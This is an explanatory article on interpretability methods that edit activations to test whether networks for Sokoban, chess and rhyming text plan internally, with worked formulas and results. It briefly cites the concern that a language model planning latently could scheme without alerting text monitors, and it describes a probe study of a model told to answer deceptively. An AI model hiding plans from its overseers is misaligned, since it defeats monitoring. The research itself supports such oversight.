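# Editing plan representations inside neural networks to test whether they cause behavior

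## What does it mean to edit a plan inside a neural network?

A neural network turns its input into an output through many intermediate numbers, which researchers call activations. In some networks that play games or write text, certain activations seem to represent things the network will do later, such as the route of a box in the puzzle game Sokoban, a chess move two turns away, or the rhyme word at the end of a line the network has yet to write. Researchers call these activations plan representations. Editing a plan representation means changing those numbers while the network runs and then letting the computation continue. If the activations do hold a plan that the network follows, its later behavior should change to match the edited plan.

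A *plan* is a sequence of actions that an agent may carry out later. *Look-ahead* means using information about possible future moves to choose the present one. *Search* requires more than look-ahead, because the agent must generate candidate sequences of actions, evaluate their consequences and choose among them. A *heuristic* is a rule that maps features of the present situation to an action without working out consequences. A chess player who attacks two pieces at once with a knight because such forks usually work is following a heuristic, while a player who makes the same move after checking the opponent's replies is looking ahead. The move looks the same in both cases, so researchers look for evidence inside the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them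 by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence.

There are two main reasons to find out whether networks plan internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, suggest that the answer might help people predict what future networks can do. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, raise the safety concern that a language model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme without alerting the people or programs monitoring its text.

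### Where the activations are

Training fixes a network's weights, the constants in its formulas, while its activations, the numbers it computes with those formulas, change with the input. The network computes activations in stages called layers, each of which uses the results of earlier layers. A group of activations forms a vector, a list of numbers that defines a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A "direction" in a network is a direction in that space.

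Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, write its update at token position i and layer ℓ as

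x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

where a is the output of the layer's attention part, which moves information between positions, and m is the output of its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes information within one position. Each layer adds to the vector, so a change at layer 10 passes into everything the later layers compute from it. After the last layer the network converts the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

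Jenner and colleagues studied the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, whose network is a transformer that uses the 64 squares of the board as its positions instead of words. The network has 15 layers, and an experimenter can change the activations at a single square and layer, such as square h4 at layer 10. The score for a move depends only on the final vectors at the squares where the piece starts and lands. This suggested to Jenner and colleagues that the network might also represent future moves at the squares they involve.

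A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and carries a hidden state, an array of activations, from one step to the next. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues examined has three recurrent layers and runs each three times before every move. They work with the part of the state called the cell state, which is laid out like the board, as an 8 by 8 grid with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. An experimenter can therefore change what the network stores about a single square at a single moment.

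### Reading a plan does not show that the network uses it

The usual way to find a plan representation is with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method and its shortcomings. A linear probe has one vector of weights, w(k), for each possible answer k, and computes

score(k) = w(k) · g

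where g is the vector of activations and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. For the Sokoban agent, g might be the 32 numbers at one square, and the possible answers might be that a box will next leave the square upward, downward, to the left, to the right, or never. Such a probe has only 160 weights, which leaves it little room to work out the answer by itself.

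A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

Networks also pick up information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.

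A more direct check is to remove the directions the probe reads. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, did this in a small recurrent network that solves mazes and Sudoku puzzles. Their probe predicted with 95.7% accuracy whether the network's answer contained a valid path from start to goal, but always guessing "valid" would have scored nearly as well, since the unedited network produced a valid path in about 92% of mazes. Removing the probes' directions from the state changed behavior very little, about as much as removing random directions. The state may still hold a usable route. When they replaced one part of it with the corresponding part from a different maze, the share of valid paths fell by 43 to 56 percentage points, so the network depended on something in the state that the probes' directions had not isolated.

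### Three kinds of edit

**Ablation** removes something to see what breaks. The simplest version sets an activation z to zero:

z ← 0

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". Zero is not always a neutral value for an activation, so some researchers put in its average over many inputs instead. To remove a single direction and leave the rest of a vector alone, Rodrigues and Kang use

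z ← z − (z · w)w

where w is the direction, scaled to length 1. If z is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then z · w is 3 and the edited vector is (0, 4). Ablation can also cut a connection between two places. Jenner and colleagues, for instance, zeroed the one number that governed how much information one chess square received from another in a particular attention unit.

**Activation patching** replaces an activation from one run with the activation from a run on a different input:

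h(destination run) ← h(source run)

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts *The Colosseum is in* and *The Louvre is in*. The experimenter saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that place carries information about the landmark. Repeating this at different places maps where the information is. Zeroing the same activations would be less informative, because they also encode that the prompt is in English and that it concerns a location, and losing any of this information could change the answer. Patching preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can detect. For example,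 an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would pick out activations that track the language. Brinkmann and colleagues also use a stricter related method, causal scrubbing, which swaps activations that a hypothesis treats as interchangeable and checks that the model's performance is preserved.

**Steering** adds a chosen direction to the activations. In the notation of *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering language models, the edit at layer ℓ is

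h(ℓ) ← h(ℓ) + αv(ℓ)

where v is the direction and the number α sets the strength of the push. A common source for v is a contrast. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes an early method that subtracts the activations on one prompt, such as "Hate", from those on an opposite prompt, such as "Love", and later methods that average such differences over many examples.

Another source is a probe. Bush and colleagues take the probe's vector for an answer, say "the agent will never step here", and add it to the Sokoban network's state at one square:

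g ← g + w(k)

Adding w(k) to g changes the probe's score for answer k from w(k) · g to w(k) · g + w(k) · w(k), so the score rises by the squared length of w(k). If w(k) has length 2, the score rises by 4 in any network. A changed probe reading at that square right after the edit therefore provides no evidence about the network. The evidence comes from how the agent then behaves and from whether a random vector of similar length would have had the same effect.

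### Features and transcoders

The single units of a language model, its neurons, are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, directions or units that respond to one recognizable concept each. One tool for finding them is the transcoder, which Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored as a wider stand-in for an MLP layer with few units active at a time. It takes the MLP's input h and computes

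z = f(W₁h + b₁)

and from z it approximates the MLP's output as W₂z + b₂. Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂, and pushes most entries of z to zero on any given input. Each entry of z is a feature, and people label it by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, is a version whose features write to several layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the company Anthropic.

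Labeled features let an experimenter choose which concept to edit. Hanna and Ameisen set a feature for an upcoming word to zero, or multiply it by five, and check whether the words leading up to it change. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with *Austin*. They then suppressed the features they had labeled "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, and the model answered *Sacramento*. The prompt had not changed, so the new answer is good evidence that the model had used an intermediate step about the state.

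The labels remain hypotheses about an imperfect copy of the model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that close to half of the features active in late layers were near-copies of single neurons. The other features varied more between training runs, which makes it harder to say they correspond to fixed parts of the original network.

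Editing features can also test which parts of a probe's direction affect behavior. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in a language model instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the probe's direction into features with a sparse autoencoder, a relative of the transcoder that re-expresses the activations at one place in the network. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating equally large sets that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random sets flipped 1%. Across five resamplings of the data, the gap between the first two kinds of set narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%.

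### Was the information needed, or was it enough?

Patching can run in two directions. Suppose a network finds the winning move on one chessboard (the clean run) and a different move on a slightly altered board (the corrupted run). Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the network needed the original information. If the winning move disappears, the network depended on it. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that one activation is enough to restore the winning move. Ablation also tests need, while steering is closer to a test of sufficiency because it shows whether a change at one place can redirect behavior.

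The two tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits. In the first, the output is right only if components A and B are both right. Corrupting A alone breaks the output, so A was needed, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't repair the output because B is still wrong. In the second circuit, the output is right if either component is right. Restoring A alone now repairs the output, while corrupting A alone has no effect because B is still right. Real networks contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which researchers disabled one component and others made up for about 70% of its lost contribution. A test of need can therefore give a weak result for a component that the network ordinarily relies on.

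An activation near the end of the network already contains the results of everything before it, so restoring it may be sufficient to bring back the right answer however the network arrived there. A late patch may therefore carry only the finished decision, and demonstrating planning requires more evidence than a successful patch.

### Measuring the effect in log odds

Many of these experiments report how far an edit moves the log odds of an action. For a probability p,

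log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log odds of ln(1), which is 0. If an edit lowers the log odds by 1, they become −1, and solving for p gives 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. The same drop takes 90% to about 77%, and 99% only to about 97%. One of the average effects that Jenner and colleagues report in chess is a drop of 1.88, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%.

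This scale makes sense because the parts of a transformer work largely by adding to scores. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a score may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so equal contributions can look very unequal when measured as probabilities. They prefer the difference between the scores of two answers, which equals the log odds when only those two answers are possible. This difference can also mislead, because the wrong answer usually starts with a high score in a corrupted run. An edit that merely damages the network will lower that score, which looks like progress toward the right answer, so they recommend checking each answer's score separately.

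## What must an edit show before it counts as evidence of planning?

A successful patch is not enough to demonstrate planning. Researchers' definitions of what else is required differ mainly on whether the network must evaluate its plan and whether the plan must shape the steps that lead to its goal.

### Competing definitions

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, researchers usually say that an agent plans if it uses a world model, a component that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The Sokoban agent has no such component, so Bush and colleagues use a definition of planning that lets the agent predict consequences by any method. They use different tests for whether the agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. To test whether it forms plans, they use probes to check whether the network represents future moves. To test whether it evaluates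 them, they watch how the decoded plan changes as the network computes, for example when the network drops a route along which the agent could not push the box. Edits test only whether the plan influences behavior. An agent that recalled a memorized route and followed it could pass the editing test without meeting their definition.

Hanna and Ameisen define a language model that has read n tokens as planning if it has a representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so t is not the next token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for t. The definition does not require the model to evaluate anything.

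The model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on can mislead experimenters who edit activations, just as it can mislead those who use probes. If it works by adding 2 to the last number, replacing its activations at "6" with those for "16" would make it continue with 18, 20 and 22. The edit would change the output several tokens ahead, even though the model never represented any number beyond the next one.

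The backward condition excludes cases where a model represents a later word but doesn't use that representation to produce the words before it. A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would satisfy the forward condition. But the model could predict "is" without knowing which city comes next, so the representation of Austin probably plays no part in producing "is". After "Someone who handles financial records is", by contrast, the model has to write "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" will follow.

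Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms but define success separately. A model plans backward if it uses its representation of the goal to choose the words leading up to it, and it succeeds if those words make the goal more likely. To measure success, they remove the last word of a couplet's second line, hide the first line and have the model complete the second line again. If the remaining words lead toward the rhyme, the model should produce it more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. They estimate chance from how often the completions fall into other rhyme families.

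Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, say that a token position and layer hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe can read the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other positions. That location is a causally active planning site only if replacing its activations with those from a run aimed at another rhyme redirects the output toward that rhyme. A location can meet the first criterion but not the second, because it may collect information about the rhyme word through attention without any later computation using it. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap when they asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal. In some models, a probe predicted the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt, but replacing the activations there, at every layer, with those from another prompt produced the other prompt's animal in under 10% of cases. The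 models may have held the choice in several places, or may not have made it yet.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, divides the best-known claim about rhyme planning into parts. The claim, from Lindsey and colleagues, is that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme word at the newline before it writes the second line. Jacopin separates three statements:

- *Position specificity*: the edit works at one position and nowhere else.
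- *Site identity*: that position is the newline, well before the rhyme, and not the position next to the output.
- *Resident plan*: features for the planned word are active at the newline before the model writes the line.

Position specificity alone is compatible with improvisation, in which the model chooses the rhyme only when it has to write it.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, offer a procedure that applies to any text. They first look for a feature whose direction w gives some future token one of the highest scores when converted into scores for words. They then subtract a multiple of w from the activations at an earlier position and let the model write the rest again. The feature counts as a planning feature if the next token changes, at least one token between it and the future token changes, and the future token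 disappears. A feature that matters only immediately before its token counts as improvisation. They answer "can't say" when the future token already appears in the prompt or the model writes nonsense after the edit.

### From disruption to adaptation

An edit that only disrupts behavior is the weakest evidence of planning, since a model may stop rhyming because it no longer recognizes the text as a poem. A language model also reads its own earlier words, so changing one word can change the rest of the line and remove the expected ending. All three changes that Nainani and colleagues look for can follow from a single changed word. In one of their coding examples, weakening a feature for a later "1" made the model write a closing bracket instead of a comma, which left no place for the "1". To guard against this, they require the feature to point to the future token. This safeguard is imperfect,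 since they report features that passed both tests although nine of their ten highest-ranked tokens seemed unrelated to the task.

Redirection is stronger evidence, because an edit can break a rhyme in many ways but has few ways of producing a particular new one. It can still happen without a plan if the edit is next to the output. A language model scores each word by multiplying its final vector h with a vector u for that word. Leaving aside the rescaling that networks apply before this step, adding αv to h gives

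(h + αv) · u = h · u + α(v · u)

If α is 5 and v · u is 2, the word's score rises by 10, which multiplies its odds against a word with an unchanged score by about 22,000. The model then writes the word whether or not it had planned to. A feature that a researcher selects because it promotes "rabbit" will also raise that word's score in this way.

An edit can also redirect the rhyme without any plan if it replaces the activations at the last word of the first line. This is close to changing that word in the prompt. A model that improvises would attend back to that word when it reached the end of the second line, and would rhyme with the replacement. The last word can therefore meet Ma and Rui's criterion for a causally active planning site even in a model that never plans, so the newline is a more informative place to test.

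A more demanding test is to predict where the edit will work and what it will produce. For a rhyme plan, the edit should work at the newline, when the model has read the first line but written none of the second. Inserting activations from a line ending in "fear" should produce rhymes with "fear", while inserting activations from an unrelated sentence should not. In Sokoban, the edit should change a square several moves ahead, since an edit to the square beside the agent might only change its next step.

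Even an effect that peaks sharply at one position can be explained without planning. Jacopin added random features at every position of a prompt and found that, in 25 of 30 draws, each feature promoted its own word most strongly at the final token. A sharp peak may therefore show only where any edit has the most effect. A peak at the newline is harder to explain this way, but the newline might store the first line's rhyme sound, which the model uses only at the end of the second line. The model would then be storing a constraint without having chosen a word or prepared for one.

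The strongest of these results is adaptation, in which the steps before the goal change so that they lead to the new goal. Almost any large edit changes some words, so changed words alone don't show adaptation. Hanna and Ameisen therefore take one line written with the edit and one written without it, remove the last word from each, and steer the model toward the new rhyme in both cases. If the edited line prepares for the new rhyme, the model should reach that rhyme more often from the edited line than from the other. Maar and colleagues test the same thing by hiding the first line, without steering the model as it completes the line.

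Adaptation can also arise without planning backward from a goal. The direction for "accountant" might overlap with the direction that promotes "an", so strengthening one would automatically strengthen the other. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the "accountant" features while freezing all the others, so the edit could affect the output only directly. The effect became much weaker, and strengthening the features did harm as often as it helped. The original edit must therefore have worked partly through other features. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. They replied that the model makes similar choices before phrases such as "is 1 dog", which are less plausible as single words.

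For longer passages, the edit might change the topic of the whole line. Pushing the model toward "rain" could make it write about clouds and puddles, which make "rain" a likely ending even if the model didn't work back from it. The model might also recall a stock phrase such as "in the night" as a whole. Neither process involves comparing possible endings, so even clear adaptation to the edit doesn't test whether the model meets Bush and colleagues' requirement of evaluation.

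### What the controls are for

Any sufficiently large change to a network's activations will change its behavior, so experimenters compare their edit with *random directions* of the same length. If the random directions work as well, the content of the edit didn't matter. Randomly chosen features are a stricter comparison than randomly generated directions, because the network's own computation varies along them. In one of Jacopin's Qwen3 models, the chosen feature raised its target word to a probability of 0.009, while the best random feature raised its own favorite word to 0.0023. Jacopin does not count this fourfold difference as evidence that the particular feature mattered. As a control, Hanna and Ameisen edited equal numbers of other active features instead of their planning features. Zeroing these sometimes harmed the model's choice of article, but strengthening them did not improve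 it. This is another reason to trust improvement toward a target more than damage.

When an edit uses a probe's vector, comparing it with vectors from untrained probes helps show how much of the effect comes from what the probe learned. Bush and colleagues scaled vectors from untrained probes to a similar length and added them to the Sokoban network in the same places as the trained ones. In the network's first layer, vectors from trained probes sent a box along the intended longer route in 56.2% of test levels, compared with 31.5% for vectors from untrained probes, so the learned vectors' contribution was smaller than the 56.2% figure alone would suggest. The researchers also counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level, to exclude edits that merely disrupted the agent.

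A *strength sweep* repeats an edit with different values of α. A weak edit may fail to reveal a real plan, while a very strong one may force the model to output a word or produce nonsense. Jacopin tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 100 and found that the best value ranged from 1 to 25 across seven combinations of model and transcoder. Using the same multiplier does not make experiments comparable, because steering vectors differ in length. Maar and colleagues multiply theirs by 1.5, but Jacopin found that such vectors had a length of 4.0 in one Llama model and 116.1 in a Gemma model, so the same multiplier gave edits of size 6 and 174, approximately. A sweep also gives the edit several chances to succeed, so a fair random control needs the same number of chances.

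Researchers should report absolute effects beside ratios, because a probability can increase thousands of times and still be very small. In the Qwen3 result above, the word's probability rose 33,860-fold, from 0.00000027 to 0.0091. This is a rise of about 10.4 in log odds, but the model would still write the word in less than 1% of attempts. Jacopin calls an effect behavioral only when the probability reaches at least 0.1.

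The measure of success can mislead if the inserted word satisfies it. Suppose an edit makes the model write "around" at the start of a line, and the model repeats the word at the end. A program that checks only the last word will count this as a new rhyme. Jacopin found such lines and counted again without them, which turned an apparent increase in the target rhyme into a decrease.

A null result needs a *positive control*, a similar edit that should work if the method works at all. Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line as well as the newline. In Llama-3.1-70B, patching all layers at the last word produced the new rhyme in 75% of lines, compared with 2% at the newline, so patching can work in that model. But in the smallest Qwen3 model, the last-word patch succeeded only 1% of the time. We can therefore conclude little from that model's null result at the newline, since the model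 may be bad at rhyming.

The experimenter should also state the smallest effect the test could have detected. Jacopin first generated 20 lines per condition, too few to distinguish a rate near zero from anything below 40%. A later patching experiment used 1,260 lines per condition and could detect a rate of 1.4%. As checks, it patched a prompt with its own activations and with those from a line that ends in the same rhyme, neither of which should change the rhyme. A third check patched a position where the two prompts had identical activations. An earlier version of the program had failed this check, which exposed an error in the code.

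### Scoring an invented rhyme edit

In an invented experiment, a model reads a first line ending in "night" and usually ends its second line with a word such as "light". At the newline, an experimenter adds a direction for rhymes with "rain", then generates 200 second lines with the edit and 200 without it. For comparison, the experimenter also tries random directions of the same length.

| Level | Invented result | Score |
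|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Rhymes with "night" fall from 160 to 70; random directions leave 152 | Pass |
| Redirection | Rhymes with "rain" rise from 2 to 90; random directions give 3; no counted line contains "rain" before its last word | Pass |
| Specificity | The same edit at other positions gives at most 4 rhymes with "rain"; a direction for "shore" at the newline gives 84 rhymes with "shore" | Pass |
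| Adaptation | With the first line hidden and the last word removed, the unedited model completes 14 of the 200 edited lines with a rhyme for "rain", against 12 of the 200 unedited lines | Fail |

The experimenter checks the failure with a positive control. When the first line actually ends in "pain", the model completes 70 of 200 second lines with a rhyme for "pain" under the same conditions. The test can therefore detect lines that lead toward "rain", and the edited lines do not lead toward it. Most likely, the newline carries a rhyme sound that the model uses at the end of the line.

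Hanna and Ameisen would call this forward planning without backward planning. Ma and Rui would call the newline a causally active planning site. Jacopin's requirements of position specificity and site identity would both be met, but whether there is a resident plan would remain open until someone found features for the expected rhyme word active at the newline in the unedited model.

If the model had instead completed 65 of the edited lines with a rhyme for "rain", the edit would pass the test of adaptation. But it might have merely turned the poem toward the weather. The experimenter could help test this by pushing the model toward "storm", which shares the subject but not the rhyme. If that push led to just as many completions that rhyme with "rain", the subject of the line would be enough to explain the result.

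## Can a Sokoban agent be made to follow a different plan?

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and four targets on an 8 by 8 grid with walls. The player pushes a box by walking into it, and cannot pull boxes or push two at once. A box pushed into a corner is therefore stuck there, and a box in the wrong corridor can block the way to everything behind it. Because these mistakes can't be undone, planning ahead helps, and researchers often use the game to study planning.

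Bush and colleagues edited the internal state of a Sokoban-playing network. In most of the levels they designed for this test, the edits made the network take a longer route than it otherwise would have. Edits in ordinary difficult levels have had weaker effects.

### The agent and the signs that it plans

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network design, which they call a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent layer whose memory forms a grid, and it updates each square of the grid using the squares around it. The three recurrent layers in Bush and colleagues' agent are of this kind, and each of their three runs before a move is a tick. If i(t) is the encoded board at move t and s is the combined state of the three layers, then

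s(t, 0) = s(t−1)

s(t, n) = f(i(t), s(t, n−1)) for n = 1, 2, 3

After the third tick, the network converts its state into a score for each possible move and carries the state over to the next move. The top layer feeds back into the bottom one at the next tick. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so information can travel faster than one square at a time.

The agent learned by trial and error. It gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Researchers call it *model-free* because it has no world model. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

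Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior, arguing that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time to think. To test whether extra time helped, they forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during these steps, so the network gained only computation. Performance rose by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which they had chosen because an earlier network failed to solve them in ten attempts. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

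Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and found that it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. This happens mostly in the first few steps of a level, and giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most circles therefore seem mainly to give the network more time.

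None of this shows what the network does with the time. It might be improving a plan, or it might need several ticks for simple rules to pass information across the board. Bush and colleagues looked inside the network to find out.

### A plan stored square by square

The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plan in two pieces of information about each square. *Agent approach direction* is the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square. *Box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or "never". The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so they could assign labels only after an episode had finished.

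The probes from section 1, which see only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer, recovered both. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's "left" predictions that are right (precision, P) with the share of true "left" squares that it finds (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This score is more informative than plain accuracy, because a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about most squares. In the second layer, probes for box push direction scored 0.91 to 0.93 for each of the four directions. Probes given only the contents of the square on the board scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

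The plan seems to be organized by place rather than time. Much larger probes, with 10,240 weights, used the entire state of a layer to predict the agent's action a given number of steps ahead, but did only slightly better than probes that used the raw board. An experimenter can therefore try to write "push this box right from here" into the state, but there is no known place to write "go left on the fifth move".

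### Writing in a longer route

Bush and colleagues designed two types of level, each with a short route and a longer one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route.

In an *Agent-Shortcut* level, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and a short path and a long path lead there. At every step of the episode, the researchers add the probe's "never" vector for agent approach direction to the state at the squares along the short path. They also edit the first square of the long path, adding the vector for the direction in which the agent would step onto it, such as "down", until the agent does so. They don't edit the rest of the long path.

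In a *Box-Shortcut* level, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. At every step, the researchers add "never" for box push direction to the squares along the short route. They also add a direction, such as "right", to the box's starting square until the agent has pushed the box off it. This test is harder because the agent must walk to the correct side of the box before each change of direction, and the edit doesn't specify those moves.

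The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it, for a total of 200 per type. They repeated the edits with five trained probes and with five untrained probes from section 2, labeled "random" below. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the standard deviation across the five probes.

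| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained probes did better than the random ones in every comparison, but the random probes' success rates varied widely. For the Agent-Shortcut edits in layer 3, the five random probes averaged 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9. Because success rates can't fall below zero, their variance is at most m(M − m), where m is the average and M is the highest rate. M must therefore be at least 69%, whichever of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation the researchers used. This means at least one random probe made the agent take the long way in more than two-thirds of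 the levels.

One possible reason is that the edits change the short path at every step, and some arbitrary vectors may make those squares look unusable. Five random probes are too few to tell how common such vectors are, even though each was tested on 200 levels. The Box-Shortcut result in layer 3 gives the best evidence that the content of the vectors mattered. The trained probes averaged 80.6% there, while the five random probes averaged 4.1%, which means that no random probe can have exceeded 20.5%.

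### Did the edit only block the short route?

Writing "never" along a route might have the same effect as building a wall across it. The agent would then take the long route because it was the only one left, and it might do so by following simple rules about open squares, without any stored plan.

Bush and colleagues decoded the agent's plan after four steps, with and without the edits. In the examples they show, the edited agent's arrows follow the long route. The edits automatically affect the probe's readings at the edited squares, but the researchers had edited only the first square of the long route. The arrows farther along it changed too, so the network must have filled in those squares itself. Blocking a route through edits may therefore change the plan much as a real wall would. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first step of a level, the decoded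 plan changed over the following steps to go around it.

These examples leave some doubt because they are illustrations rather than a count over all 400 levels. The edited agent may also be in a different position after four steps, which could explain part of the new plan. Decoding the plan before the agent's first move would show whether the plan changed before the behavior did.

A more direct check is to leave out the "never" edits and write only the directions on the long route. Success fell in both types of level, but far more in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Blocking therefore explains much of the high success rate for the agent's own path, but less of the effect on boxes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the agent's movements largely by avoiding squares, and relies less on avoidance when planning routes for boxes.

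They also varied the strength of the edits and wrote directions on zero to three squares of the long route. Edits of intermediate strength worked best. Writing on more squares made weak edits more effective but strong edits less effective, probably because many strong edits push the network's state far from anything it normally computes.

### Solving levels the agent normally fails

An edit that makes an agent take a worse route might succeed partly by confusing it. Confusion is much less likely to make an agent solve a puzzle it normally fails, so Bush and colleagues also designed 200 *Cutoff* levels, again from 25 originals. In each, a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target earns a point but seals the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps,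 but it solved the vast majority when given them.

In a similar set of levels, longer corridors required more thinking steps. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2, but it needed three when the length was 14. In the decoded plans the researchers show, a path grows backward from the far end of the corridor during the thinking steps. When it reaches the entrance, the planned push of the first box changes.

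The Cutoff edits are meant to produce the same result without the extra time. One writes a direction at the first box's square so that the agent will push the box out of the way. The other writes a direction at the target in the corridor entrance to represent the agent stepping onto that square on its way in. Neither writes "never" at any square. The researchers tried each edit alone and both together, repeating them at every tick until the first box moved. With suitable layers and strengths, all three versions led the agent to solve levels that it otherwise failed.

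The edit to the box nearly specifies the correct first push, so it shows little more than redirection. The edit to the agent's path is more revealing because it specifies nothing about the box. To benefit from it, the network has to combine the information that the agent will walk through the entrance with the fact that a box there would be in the way. This is a form of adaptation, as described in section 2, because changing a later step altered the earlier steps that prepare for it. The network may not be comparing whole plans, though, since a learned rule against pushing boxes onto squares in the agent's path would have the same effect.

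Editing the agent's path worked very well in the second layer, while editing the box did no better there than random vectors. In the third layer, editing the box worked much better than editing the path. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned routes in the second layer or between the second and third. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they neither identified nor disabled the computation that would detect these conflicts.

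### Do the edits work in ordinary levels?

Taufeeque and colleagues object that Bush and colleagues tested their edits only on simple handcrafted levels. They ran their own edits on the hard set of standard Sokoban levels, which an earlier DRC agent had failed to solve in ten attempts each. They also found that simply adding a probe's vector was not precise enough there. Their method raises the probe's score to a chosen value α:

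h ← h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / (p · p)

where h is the state at a square and p is the probe's vector for the desired direction. If the score h · p is 4, α is 30 and p · p is 4, the edit adds 6.5 times p, and the new score is 4 + 6.5 × 4, or 30. If the score is already above α, nothing changes. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

At each step, the researchers edited the network's representation of the square where a box or the agent was, then checked whether that box or agent moved in the chosen direction. Boxes did so in 49.3% of cases and the agent in 7.1%. Edits based on probes for which box the agent would push next, or which target it would fill next, worked about 5% of the time. The box result is substantial because the chosen direction was often a bad move in a hard puzzle.

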